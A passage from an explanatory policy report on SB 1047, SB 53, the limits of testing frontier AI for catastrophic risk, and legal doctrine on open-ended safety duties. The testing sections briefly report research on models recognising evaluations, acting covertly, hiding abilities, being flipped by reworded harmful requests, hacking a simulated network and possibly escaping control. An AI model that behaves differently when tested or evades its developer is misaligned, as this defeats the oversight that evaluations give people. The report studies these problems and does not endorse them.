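Supporters answered the charge of vagueness by saying that developers already had to take reasonable care. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide supporting the bill, called reasonable care "an extremely common legal standard". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cited the general duty of ordinary care in section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code as existing law.

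This is a good answer to the objection that the bill invented an unfamiliar concept. It is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether to release a model, because SB 1047 would have applied the duty before there was an accident to examine. Whether such an open-ended duty gives developers fair notice is a separate legal question.

Two Democratic members of Congress from California thought the amendments did not fix the bill's main problem. In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections but still opposed the bill. They wrote that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". Researchers did not agree on definitions. They preferred to prevent chemical, biological,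 radiological and nuclear attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons.

Their objection applies to more than the choice between "assurance" and "care". If nobody knows which tests reveal a dangerous model, a court can't easily say which tests a careful developer would run. It could still identify gross failures, such as running no tests at all or ignoring an alarming result. The underdeveloped science is therefore a strong reason not to expect the duty to settle close cases, but a weaker reason not to have one. Controls on laboratory equipment also do nothing about cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

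Wiener answered people who wanted to wait by telling TechCrunch, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Assembly committee quoted a similar warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Letting the state enforce only honesty before harm would have removed the bill's main means of prevention, because a company could then have openly published a weak plan and released a dangerous model, and no official could have stopped it outside an emergency.

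In a second letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, dated August 21, Anthropic (2024) acknowledged that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules. The company considered the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

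Anthropic still had two worries about enforcement before harm. Auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including its language about reasonable care, under regulations that an agency might write badly. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction for any breach, which the company called "a vector for overreach".

In the letter, Anthropic also expected that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in perhaps two or three. If both forecasts were right, dangerous models could arrive before anyone knew what rules to apply to them.

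### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to which models it covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

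The first objection has some force, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But it is an argument for covering more models, which could hold back innovation, another of Newsom's concerns. The second objection, about where a model is used, applies better to a hiring tool than to a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent. That model is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, regardless of where the company meant people to use it.

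Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state should require safety protocols and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He was also willing to have California act without Congress. But he did not mention reasonable care, audits or injunctions, so the veto left open whether the state should be able to act against a developer before harm occurs, and on what evidence.

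After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a working group to design a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Exactly a year after rejecting SB 1047, he signed its successor, SB 53. The California Governor's Office described the new law as "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Like SB 1047, SB 53 uses computing power to determine which models it covers.

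In his veto message, Newsom had insisted that any California law rest on "empirical evidence and science". As an example of such work, he cited guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still developing.

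## Can any test show that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe?

Newsom wanted AI law to rest on evidence, and developers and governments now collect a good deal of it. But no test directly measures the chance that a model will contribute to fifty deaths, so testers rely on proxy tests. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the chain from measurement to catastrophe looks like this:

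| What someone measures | How | What they must assume to reach the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | count the arithmetic operations | more computation produces a more capable model |
| Benchmark score | ask the model hard virology questions | a model that answers questions well can also help with long, complex tasks |
| Capability in a realistic task | give a novice the model and a difficult problem to solve on a computer | the help still matters in a laboratory |
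| Help to a real attacker | compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't | the volunteers and their harmless task resemble a terrorist and a weapon |
| Probability of catastrophe | nobody can measure it, so analysts estimate it | |

Training compute is the weakest proxy for danger, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability. A benchmark score is a better proxy, but it is hard to say what score should cause concern. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, an essay on a draft of the EU's code for AI developers, gives the example of a hypothetical quiz about building a nuclear fusor. A high score would be unsurprising, because models are good at memorising the internet, and according to the essay it probably would not make a developer stop training.

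Two studies from February 2026 show how much results can differ between tasks on a computer and work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

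Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with access to leading models, 4 completed the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with models did slightly better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

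That range includes both no help at all and more than double the chance of success. So few people finished that a trial would need roughly 600 participants to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is better evidence about real attackers than Zhang's study, but it used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

The step from a model's help to a catastrophe has the least evidence behind it. An analyst has to guess how many people will try to make a weapon, whether they can get the materials, whether the police will catch them and how many people the weapon would kill. The trial's range is 0.74 to 2.62, a factor of about 3.5, but a guess about how many terrorists will try could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

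### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester sends a model a series of dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. Let *p* be the chance that it fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

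The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is approximately:

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 3,000 trials with no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If people later made a million similar requests, up to about a thousand might get a harmful answer. Most of those answers would never lead to an attack, so this figure isn't a bound on the chance of catastrophe.

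A tester would need 3 billion trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a billion, the limit that aviation uses for catastrophic failures per flight hour. At one trial per second, that would take 95 years. A developer could finish in five weeks by running a thousand short prompts at once, but realistic tasks are expensive. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a recent hacking test cost $168. At that price, 3 billion runs would cost about $500 billion.

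Small tests still have some use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a test with no failures should change someone's estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of harmful prompts. By Kaur's formula, if the model passes all 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark, the probability of the 1% rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

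Better testers can help more than longer lists of prompts. Kaur describes a hypothetical team of attackers that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand tries. But the team's success rates are hard to establish, because someone would have to test the team on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

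### Why AI trials break the assumptions

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations the model will meet in use. Suppose a tester takes 30 dangerous requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the model's answer depends mainly on the underlying request, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is closer to one in ten than one in a thousand.

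Tests can also miss occasional failures if they use each prompt only once or a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes sending models the same prompts repeatedly. One small model, from Google's Gemma family, failed about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to remove randomness from its answers.

Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, rewording them until the model complies, and they can then reuse and share the wording that worked. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor rewording switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. A model that fails on only one ordinary request in a million might still fail every time for someone who has found the right wording.

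A test result can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

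Some models can tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test roughly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

A model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being tested, hide an ability, or behave badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites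 other work in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. Where the effect is large, running more trials would measure a model's behaviour in tests more precisely but would not show how it behaves outside them.

### A proposal to certify failure rates

Levy and Perl think governments could still certify AI systems statistically. Their proposal, from April 2026, has two stages:

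1. A public authority fixes the highest failure rate it will tolerate, and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it.
2. A tester samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the tolerated rate.

Levy and Perl argue that engineers can't work out the tolerable rate for themselves. They compare it to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in return for mobility, and say the authority should set the rate publicly before anyone tests the system. They propose a process like the decades of expert deliberation behind aviation's limit, and note that no major jurisdiction has started one for AI.

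Their worked example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians. They use aviation's limit of a one in a billion chance of failure per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The testing software repeatedly adds small random disturbances to a picture of a pedestrian and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, the software can estimate how often a wrong answer would score above the correct one, even if that never happened during the test.

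An assumption about the shape of the curve thus replaces billions of trials. On small aviation networks, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were within 1% of it. But to cover pedestrians in general, the tester has to average over many pictures and add a margin of error, using Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence, this formula requires about 23,000 pictures for a margin of one in a hundred, and about 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion.

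The method could plausibly certify that a brake meets a modest target in stated conditions. It is much less suited to a frontier model that might help a terrorist. Levy and Perl say the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and a developer must repeat the test after any material update. When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but that margin is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

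The range of inputs is also harder to define for an AI model than for a brake, where the manufacturer can list conditions such as glare and scratches. An AI developer would have to list the prompts a terrorist might type.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether to release a model. A regulator or developer also needs an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk, or the evidence, at which they will treat the model as safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), a review of the field, found no agreed criterion for frontier AI.

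Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards under a developer's safety framework, its published plan for handling catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it. For example, a model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent poses far less risk on a locked research server than on a free public website.

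Companies also apply their thresholds differently. Some use them to decide when to stop development or release, while others use them to decide when to add stronger safeguards. Many leave no safety margin for tests that underestimate a model. It can also be unclear whether a company has followed its own framework, as in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

Another approach is to assess marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to existing risk. This is sensible if the baseline is fixed, as it roughly is in SB 53's exclusion for information already public. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

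If the baseline changes with each release, the total risk can grow without any model exceeding the limit. Suppose every new model may be at most 10% riskier than the one before it. After ten releases, the newest model could be 2.6 times as risky as the original. Two companies that use each other's models as the baseline could raise the risk in the same way.

There is also no agreed way to add up different risks. A model's biology and hacking risks might each be acceptable alone but not together. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

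### Hacking is easier to test than pathogens or escape

The best recent evidence of a dangerous capability comes from cybersecurity. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

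Earlier tests had a deliberately planted way in, but this one did not. The models had to find their own, and they did original security research to do it. Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a large company:

- the models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use;
- the network had automated defences, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding;
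- a misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended;
- the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one of the usual Windows protections was off;
- the goal was narrow: to recover the scrambled password of one administrator.

Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and Zorz reports that the institute thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The institute describes its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

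Even with these conditions, the test avoids most of the assumptions needed to predict harm from a benchmark score. The model does the hacking itself, so nobody has to guess how much it would help a person. Nobody gets hurt, the tester can repeat the attack for a few hundred dollars, and the model either recovers the password or doesn't. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on that network.

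How often GPT-6 Astra would succeed on other networks is less certain, and another set of tests suggests it is less capable. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a test of finding unknown flaws in real systems. A regulator could reach different conclusions about the model depending on which tests it used.

Good tests also quickly become too easy. According to Thesis9, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing its network and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. If a legislature had written that network into a statute as the hardest level, regulators could already compare the capabilities of the two Astra models on it only by cost and speed.

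Biological misuse is much harder to test. No responsible tester would ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so trials use harmless substitutes. The trials also need people to do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to measure the effect of AI models, and newer models had overtaken those by the time the results came out. A government could run larger trials, but it would have to keep repeating them as new models came out. Student volunteers may also be less determined than someone who wants to kill people.

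Loss of control is even harder to test for, because it depends on what a model would do as well as what it can do. Testers can measure some of the necessary skills, such as hacking. To find out whether a model would use them to evade its developer, testers must give it an opportunity that it does not detect as a test, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this is getting harder. A fully realistic test would give the model a real chance to escape, so it could cause the event it is meant to prevent. Ziosi and colleagues add that there is little historical data for estimating the risk.

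### Danger is easier to prove than safety

One successful break-in proves that a model can break into that network, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, might have done so with more time or different prompts. For the same reason, three months of fruitless work by biologists would not have settled the question under SB 1047.

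Kaur makes the same distinction mathematically. If testers can reproduce a harmful output and their method rarely gives false alarms, they have strong evidence that the model can produce it. For rare harms, a clean result is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a model that has it is almost as likely to pass the test.

Developers could more easily show that a model lacked a dangerous ability when models were weak. Inference Magazine describes how a developer could give an early model such as GPT-3 some multiple-choice biology questions, see it do badly and conclude that it was no more useful to a weapon-maker than a web search. This test was cheap, and it was fairly convincing because a model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to manage harder work. Current models pass the easy tests, so developers need longer and more expensive ones to show that a dangerous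 ability is missing.

OpenAI faced this problem before it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. The UK test later gave positive evidence for the rating.

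SB 1047's original wording called for developers to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, which is harder than showing that a model has one. A law could instead require particular safeguards once a test has found such a capability. An official could then cite a successful break-in as evidence that the duty applied, and check whether the company had installed the safeguards.

The official would still want to know whether the safeguards work. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The UK result can't show whether those measures would stop a determined attacker, because the model was tested without its safeguards. To show that they would, a tester has to try to get past them and fail, but attackers can keep trying after the test ends.

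## Does an open-ended safety duty leave developers unable to know what the law requires?

A legislature that can't specify which tests a model must pass can still require its developer to take reasonable care. The objection is that the developer can't know what this duty requires when it has to act. Suppose a company must decide in March whether three months of failed attempts by biologists to misuse a model are enough to justify releasing it. If a court rules two years later that a careful developer would have tested for six months, the company broke the law in March, but nobody could have told it so at the time.

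The company might test for a year to be safe, which delays a useful product. It might keep the model out of the state. Or it might decide that no amount of testing will protect it, and test for only two days. Andreessen Horowitz predicted in its letter on SB 1047 that developers would leave California, and pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently said they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This example shows that companies sometimes leave a market over regulation, but not that they leave because the rules are vague.

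People can follow an open-ended duty even if they find out only afterwards what a court considers prudent, as drivers in fog do. The objection therefore has to be that AI developers have much less to help them judge what is prudent than drivers do.

### When a precise rule is worth writing

Kaplow argues that a rule is preferable to an open-ended duty when the same situation comes up often, because rules cost more to write but less to apply. For example, a traffic survey to set a speed limit might cost a few thousand dollars, but thousands of drivers a day then know how fast they may go.

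Although catastrophes are rare, whether a rule is worth writing depends on how often the duty applies, and a duty to test models before release applies at every release. Suppose it would cost $60 million to work out a sound pass mark for a biology test, and a settled pass mark would save $2 million per release in lawyers, experts and court time. The savings would cover the cost after 30 releases, which would take 18 months if five developers each released four models a year.

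The bigger problem is how quickly the technology changes. If models outgrow the biology test after a year, the rule will have saved only $40 million, and the lawmaker will have to pay for a new one. Models outgrew the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in less than a year.

This suggests writing rules for the parts of safety work that stay the same from one model to the next, such as keeping test records, reporting incidents within a fixed number of days and controlling who can copy a model's weights. An open-ended duty is better suited to deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, because a court can use whatever people have learned by the time it hears the case. But this also makes the duty seem unfair, since a court that knows which attack eventually worked may find it hard to judge a developer by what was known on the day of release.

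### Too much care, or too little

A company that doesn't know what a court will require can take either too much care or too little. Calfee and Craswell showed this with an economic model in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a Federal Trade Commission working paper. They returned to the subject in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

In their model, a company chooses how much risk *x* to impose on other people. It gains *B(x)* and causes expected harm *L(x)*. *F(x)* is the chance that a court will decide that *x* was more than the law allowed and make the company pay for the harm. The company maximises:

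*B(x) − F(x)L(x)*

Two forces act on the company. It may never have to pay, so it has a reason to be less careful than it should be. But being more careful also lowers *F(x)*, the chance that it will have to pay for anything, so it has a reason to be more careful than it should be. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x\**, the balance between them is:

*[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)*

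Here *L′* and *F′* are the rates at which expected harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The company takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

A hypothetical developer choosing between three testing programmes illustrates both outcomes. If a court finds the developer liable, the developer pays for all the harm.

| | Basic testing | Thorough testing | Exhaustive testing | What the developer chooses |
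|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $10 million | $50 million | $80 million | |
| Expected harm that remains | $200 million | $100 million | $85 million | |
| Total cost to society | $210 million | $150 million | $165 million | |
| Developer's cost if the law clearly requires thorough testing | $210 million | $50 million | $80 million | thorough |
| Developer's cost if its chance of liability is 90%, 50% or 10% | $190 million | $100 million | $88.5 million | exhaustive |
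| Developer's cost if its chance of liability is 25%, 20% or 15% | $60 million | $70 million | $93 million | basic |

Thorough testing is best for society, and a clear law produces it. In the next row, the court is uncertain but tends to notice care. Exhaustive testing costs $30 million more than thorough testing and prevents only $15 million more harm, but it cuts the developer's expected payments by $41.5 million, so the developer tests exhaustively. In the last row, the court rarely finds anyone liable and can hardly tell good testing from bad, so the developer does the minimum.

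The science of AI testing makes the last row a real danger, because a court might not see much difference between three months of biology trials and six. Calfee and Craswell also found that too little care is most likely when the right precautions would reduce the risk almost to zero, because extra care then prevents little harm that the company would have to pay for. Many people would want that level of safety from a law against catastrophes. But they also showed that companies that dislike risk lean towards too much care, which fits Andreessen Horowitz's worry about executives facing perjury charges.

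The table assumes that the developer pays for actual harm. Before harm occurs, it would pay a fine instead. Suppose the fine is $10 million, the most that SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered. With the 90%, 50% and 10% chances of liability, basic testing would cost the developer $19 million including the expected fine, thorough testing $55 million and exhaustive testing $81 million. The developer would choose basic testing, even though more testing would make liability less likely. Clearer wording wouldn't fix this, because small fines are a separate problem from vague duties. If the law plainly required thorough testing, the developer could still do only basic testing, pay the fine and save $30 million.

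Uncertainty can also cost companies money without improving safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) describes a model in which more uncertainty hurts companies if officials are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law.

### When is a law too vague to be constitutional?

American companies can ask a court to strike down a vague law, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires fair warning of what a law prohibits. The leading case on vagueness in business regulation is about drug paraphernalia. In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside asked which of its goods the law covered. The village attorney advised the owner to clear a section of the store that held key chains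 and earrings as well as water pipes. Flipside sued instead of applying for a licence, and a federal appeals court agreed that the law was too vague.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). The Court repeated the usual reasons for striking down vague laws, that they trap innocent people and let police, judges and juries make policy case by case. But it said economic regulation faces a less strict test because such laws often cover a narrower subject, businesses can be expected to read them before acting, and a business may be able to ask officials what the laws mean.

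Flipside was challenging the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so it also had to show that the law was vague in all of its applications. It couldn't, because the village's guidelines named one of the items it sold, roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible" standard from a law that sets no standard at all. It added that officials' regulations will often be enough to clarify an uncertain business law.

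A duty of reasonable care for AI developers would probably survive a similar challenge, because a developer that does no safety testing would clearly violate it. If the state sued the company that ran three months of biology trials, the company could still argue that it couldn't have known from the law that six months were necessary.

Rice writes in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that the 1982 decision calls for closer review of criminal laws and of laws that threaten constitutional rights. An AI law with criminal penalties would therefore be easier to challenge as vague. A law that restricts what a model can tell people might be too, if a court treats the model's answers or code as speech. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* that courts have held computer code to be a form of protected expression.

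A recent case could have tested the phrase "reasonable care." Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as bias in hiring software. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that xAI called several of the law's terms, including "reasonable care," unconstitutionally vague. The Justice Department joined the case, but Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department objected to an exception for algorithms that promote diversity.

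The law changed before the court decided the question. In late April, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a judge had paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that the replacement is narrower and takes effect in January 2027. The state's attorney general has proposed rules to explain what the new law requires, which is the kind of clarification the Supreme Court had in mind.

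### General duties that officials enforce before anyone is hurt

Workplace law in the United States and Britain has relied on open-ended safety duties for about fifty years. The American "general duty clause", in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but doesn't list the hazards.

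Courts made the general duty clause in US workplace safety law more definite. In *National Realty* (1973), a federal appeals court held that the government must specify the steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and would probably have helped.

For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no general rule on combustible dust for most factories. Its inspectors can still cite a factory under the general duty clause when dangerous amounts have built up, even if nothing has exploded. To show that the industry recognises the hazard and knows how to reduce it, they can point to standards from the National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation.

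An employer's own precautions can also count as evidence that it knew of a danger. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, OSHA cited the company under the clause, and SeaWorld argued that the clause had given it no fair warning. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2014, finding that SeaWorld's safety protocols showed it knew working close to the whales was dangerous, and that it could have anticipated having to extend measures it had already used after earlier incidents.

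A similar clause for AI could count the dangers that developers describe in their own safety frameworks as recognised, but companies might then write less candid frameworks. Officials would also have to name a precaution that works. They could do this if a developer left its model's weights on a poorly protected server, but it would be much harder if the model might help with a pathogen in ways that the developer's tests missed.

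Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. It said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

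This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An American court could excuse a developer for skipping a $1 billion precaution that would prevent only $400 million of expected harm. A British court might not consider a cost two and a half times the benefit grossly disproportionate. The Act also requires the accused employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so the employer is likely to lose if nobody knows whether a precaution was worth its cost.

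British prosecutors can act before anyone is injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for poorly maintained cooling towers that could have spread the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution didn't have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, because the risk to the public was enough. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can also order it to stop without first going to court. Approved codes of practice describe how employers can comply, and an employer that ignores one must show that it met the duty another way.

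But the people who worked out what these duties required could learn from past accidents. Engineers had studied dust explosions, and doctors had traced outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease elsewhere to cooling towers. Of the catastrophes the AI laws cover, hacking comes closest to this, because security teams deal with real attacks all the time.

### The benzene case

Workplace law also shows what can happen when an agency tries to write a precise rule without enough data. Benzene, an industrial chemical found in petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little direct evidence of leukaemia at or below 10 parts per million, but it reasoned that no one had established a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

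The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that "safe" did not mean free of risk. OSHA therefore had to show, before tightening the limit, that workers more likely than not faced a "significant risk" under the old one. It could not make industry prove that the old limit was safe.

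Stevens roughly illustrated what "significant" meant. A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions that might overprotect workers, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

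Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that this left workers to bear the danger when science could not yet measure it. Later events lend his objection some support. In 1987 OSHA again adopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a risk assessment. It estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's figure of one in a thousand. For the estimate, OSHA drew on studies of rubber workers, some of whom had died of leukaemia.

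Nobody can make a similar count of people killed by frontier models. To restrict a model, an AI regulator that had to meet the benzene test would need positive evidence, such as a successful break-in during testing, and a defensible argument from that evidence to the chance of mass harm. Being unable to rule out a catastrophe would not be enough. The 1980 decision interprets one federal statute, so it doesn't bind state legislatures or stop Congress from writing an AI law with a lower burden of proof.

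Stevens's odds also suit catastrophes poorly, because they measure the danger to one person. If an AI incident were certain to kill 50 random Americans, each American's chance of dying in it would be only about one in 7 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive addressed this problem in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its guide to how it makes decisions. It proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of the accident exceeds one in 5,000 per year.

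A legislature could put a number like that into an AI law. Developers would then know how much risk the law allowed, but not whether a model met the limit. Engineers can estimate the danger from a chemical plant partly by counting how often valves and pipes fail, but they have no comparable figures for a model and the people who might misuse it.

### Precise requirements can miss their purpose

A legislature that writes only rules it can check has to choose something measurable to stand in for safety. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects cases in which such a choice went wrong. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it did not count as being in orbit. The missile could still strike the United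 States from space and avoid the early warning system.

New technology can also make a precise rule obsolete without anyone trying to evade it. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for digital music recorders, expecting people to use digital tape, and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law didn't cover the device, because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

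LawAI doesn't conclude that lawmakers should avoid proxies altogether. A speed limit of 55 is useful even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. LawAI recommends reviewing proxies often, updating them quickly and stating a rule's purpose in its text.

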